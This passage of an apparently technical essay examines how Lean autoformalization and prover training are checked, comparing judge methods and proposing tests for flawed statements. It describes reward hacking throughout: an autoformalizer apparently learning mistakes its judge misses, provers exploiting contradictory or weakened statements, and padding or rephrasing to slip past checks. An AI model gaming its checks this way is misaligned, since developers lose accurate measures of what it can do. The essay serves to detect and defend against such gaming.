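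The simplest method uses a judge that reads the problem and the Lean statement and decides whether they match. The second method translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the two versions. Both methods accept a translation only if four runs agree. The third, LeanScorer, splits the problem into conditions and conclusions, looks for each one in the Lean statement, and combines the results into a score.

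The simple judge accepted every correct translation, but 27% of the translations it accepted were wrong. The published figures imply that about 54 of the 98 translations were correct and 44 wrong, and that this judge accepted about 20 of the wrong ones. Back-translation accepted about two wrong translations but rejected half of the correct ones. LeanScorer accepted about three wrong translations and rejected six correct ones. LeanScorer's results may be slightly better here than they would be on other translations, because its cutoff of 0.6 was also the best one for these 98.

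Yu and colleagues say that a single major mismatch should count heavily against a translation, but under their printed formula, a translation with three of four parts matching perfectly scores at least 0.75, even when the fourth part is badly wrong. Their code may differ from the formula.

### A pool of 1,000 statements

Suppose a pool has 800 faithful statements and 200 wrong ones, and each judge performs as it did on the 98 translations. The last column uses the success rates from the earlier example, 40% on wrong statements and 5% on faithful ones.

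| Filter | Wrong statements caught | Faithful statements rejected | What remains | Wrong share of pool | Wrong share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 200 wrong, 800 faithful | 20% | 67% |
| Simple judge | 55% | 0% | 91 wrong, 800 faithful | 10% | 48% |
| Back-translation | 95% | 50% | 9 wrong, 400 faithful | 2% | 15% |
| LeanScorer | 93% | 11% | 14 wrong, 711 faithful | 2% | 14% |

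Even with the simple judge, nearly half of the accepted proofs would prove wrong statements. The two stricter methods, back-translation and LeanScorer, prevent this about equally well, but back-translation discards 400 faithful problems while LeanScorer discards only 89.

Those 89 are unlikely to be a random sample, because a problem with many conditions gives a judge more chances to report a mismatch that isn't there. Suppose 600 of the faithful problems are short and 200 are long, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. The overall loss is still about 11%, but two thirds of the lost problems are long (60 of 90), and these may be the ones a strong prover would learn most from.

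The last column is probably optimistic because it assumes that the wrong statements a judge misses are no easier to exploit than those it catches. But a judge can easily overlook an error like the exponent in mathd_algebra_275. A developer could therefore use a judge and the `False` test together, since that test doesn't depend on how the statement looks.

### When the judge's verdict becomes a reward

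Yu and colleagues went beyond filtering and trained the translator itself, an autoformalizer also called Mathesis. They started from Kimina-Autoformalizer, which its developers had trained by expert iteration. The model wrote 14 translations of each problem. A translation earned one point if it compiled and another if a language model judged it appropriate, and GRPO then reinforced the translations with higher scores.

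Because the points are added, a wrong translation that compiles still earns one point. If the other 13 translations earn nothing, training makes the wrong one more likely. FormaRL, by contrast, rewards a translation only if it passes both tests.

In a second stage, a prover tried to prove the translations that had passed both tests. The autoformalizer then learned to prefer translations that led to a proof over those that didn't. The following table shows the results with one translation per problem, as percentages of all problems. LeanScorer classified the translations as faithful or unfaithful, and the last column is the difference between the previous two.

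| Benchmark | Model | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful | Compiled but judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam problems | Kimina-Autoformalizer | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| | Mathesis, first stage | 88 | 45 | 43 |
| | Mathesis, both stages | 93 | 50 | 43 |
| Putnam problems | Kimina-Autoformalizer | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| | Mathesis, first stage | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| | Mathesis, both stages | 38 | 10 | 28 |
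| miniF2F | Kimina-Autoformalizer | 83 | 61 | 22 |
| | Mathesis, first stage | 92 | 69 | 23 |
| | Mathesis, both stages | 99 | 79 | 20 |

Training produced more faithful translations, but on the two harder benchmarks it also produced more wrong translations that compile. A pipeline that checked only for compilation would accept over five times as many wrong Putnam statements from the trained model as from the original one. The trained model therefore still needs a filter.

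The model may also have learned to satisfy the judge. In one place, the paper describes the judge in the reward as a model that answers "appropriate" or "inappropriate", but in another it refers to signals from LeanScorer. If LeanScorer supplied the reward, it was used both to train the model and to measure its progress.

Lean experts reviewed LeanScorer-approved translations of 50 entrance exam problems and found only 35 (70%) correct after the first stage. In the earlier test with 98 translations, 94% of those LeanScorer approved had been correct. The lower rate is what one would expect if training had taught the autoformalizer to make mistakes that LeanScorer doesn't detect.

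Other explanations are possible. A different autoformalizer, Herald, had written the 98 translations, and the experts in the later review were told to reject weakened statements. Whatever the reason, a judge's accuracy on one model's translations does not reliably predict its accuracy on another's. Developers who use a judge as a reward should have people check a new sample as training proceeds.

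### When the prover's success becomes a reward

In the second stage, if a judge accepts a weakened statement, the prover is likely to succeed on it, and the autoformalizer learns to produce more like it. Yousefzadeh and Cao made a similar objection to what appears to be an early version of the pipeline, which didn't compare the translation with the original problem. An autoformalizer that simplified a problem could therefore get full credit once the prover had solved the easier version.

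Yu and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. After the second stage, the experts judged 39 of 50 approved exam translations correct, up from 35, and 46 of 50 on miniF2F, up from 45. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results are evidence against a large increase in weakened statements.

The average proof also became slightly longer, from 31.3 to 33.4 tactics on the exam problems. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the statements hadn't become easier. This evidence is weak because the average covers only solved problems. Long proofs of newly solved hard problems could raise the average even if other statements had become trivial.

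Some translations became easier to prove without changing their meaning. In one problem about a factory's profit, the first-stage model had introduced an integral where simple algebra was enough. The prover failed in all 32 attempts on that version and succeeded in 28 of 32 on the later one. So preferring provable translations has a benefit, but how safe it is depends on how accurately the judge compares them with the original.

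### Suspicious successes

A solved statement gives developers something extra to examine, the proof itself. For contradictory hypotheses, they can simply replace the conclusion with `False` and run the same proof again. With mathd_algebra_275, this works immediately:

```lean
example (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) : False := by
  norm_num at h
```

An ordinary proof by contradiction normally fails this test because it needs the assumption that the conclusion is false to reach the contradiction. The test is therefore more precise than searching the proof for `exfalso` or similar words. It can still miss a proof that mentions the assumption without needing it, because such a proof may fail for a superficial reason. A few fresh attempts to prove `False` would catch some of these cases.

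Unused hypotheses are another possible sign that a formal statement is wrong. In the example about complex numbers, the proof doesn't use the hypothesis about the tangent of θ. In the weakened theorem about infinitely many primes, the proof chooses p = 2 without using n. Li and colleagues use Lean to find and remove unused hypotheses before creating counterexample problems, although for a different purpose. They point out that a hypothesis used in one proof may still be unnecessary for the theorem.

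Many faithful statements also contain hypotheses that a clever proof doesn't need, so rejecting every statement with an unused hypothesis would discard good ones. And if leaving a hypothesis unused lowered the reward, a prover could learn to mention it in a pointless line. It is safer to flag unused hypotheses only to choose statements for review.

Proof length is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe a 1985 Olympiad problem whose handwritten Lean proof takes more than 1,200 lines, while Kimina-Prover's failed attempt had three. If Lean had accepted that attempt, someone should have checked whether the formal statement was wrong. But they also report that an earlier model, Goedel-Prover, could only prove theorems with proofs of about ten lines or fewer, whereas Kimina-Prover could write proofs of several hundred lines. A short proof may therefore reflect the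 prover's habits, or a powerful Lean tactic, rather than a wrong statement. Rewarding longer proofs would also encourage padding.

Yousefzadeh and Cao don't test proof length as a training filter. A filter based on pass rates, like the one in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, would remove many statements with very short proofs, but it would also remove easy problems whose formal statements are faithful.

Some flaws are visible before anyone attempts a proof. Yu and colleagues show a translation that made the claim to be proved a hypothesis and left only `True` as the conclusion. They discard all such statements. In another example, the conclusion appeared word for word among the hypotheses. A program can find both patterns with very little compute, but an autoformalizer trained against such a check could learn to restate the conclusion as a hypothesis in slightly different words.

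### Tests with known answers

Developers can test a definition on small cases, as DeepMind did with the OEIS conjectures. In the faulty ProverBench theorem about the product of k² + 1, the product for p = 3 should be 2 × 5 = 10, but the Lean version gives 1 × 2 = 2. A test lemma that required 10 would have exposed the error. The expected value must come from a reliable source, because an autoformalizer that writes both the definition and the test can make the same mistake in both.

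When a problem has a single known answer, wrong answers can be used to test its formal statement. The prover by Lin and colleagues, for example, earns a double reward when one proof works for two different answers. A vacuous statement allows every answer, so the test can expose it too. But the test misses a wrong statement that still has only one answer, and it doesn't apply to problems without a unique answer.

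When Lean tested only the first two answers that the smaller prover listed, the method flagged 2.7% of the statements, using 19,800 Lean checks. Testing every candidate answer raised this to 4.1% but needed 142,400 checks, about seven times as many. These tests take far less human time than reading statements, but the computation they need grows quickly if developers repeat them for millions of translations.

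### Checking again as the prover improves

A stronger prover can find flaws that an earlier filter missed, so a single check at the start of training isn't enough. The team that corrected ProofNet ran a prover in each of three rounds and read its proofs. A training team could similarly apply the `False` test and a judge to newly solved statements after every round. With one attempt per statement, the unfiltered pool in the example above would produce 120 solved statements to check instead of 1,000.

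This would miss flaws that the prover hasn't exploited yet, but those haven't affected its training through rewards. The remaining danger is flawed statements that pass every automatic test, such as those with a slightly weakened conclusion. People can estimate how common these are by reading a random sample of the solved statements. If they read only suspicious-looking proofs, they will find more errors per hour but won't learn the overall error rate.

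The remedy for an exploit found late depends on the training method. In expert iteration, developers can delete the proof from the collection and fine-tune again from the original model. In policy-gradient training, the exploit has already changed the weights, and deleting the statement only prevents further updates from it. To undo the earlier updates, developers must return to a checkpoint from before the prover found the exploit and repeat the training since then.
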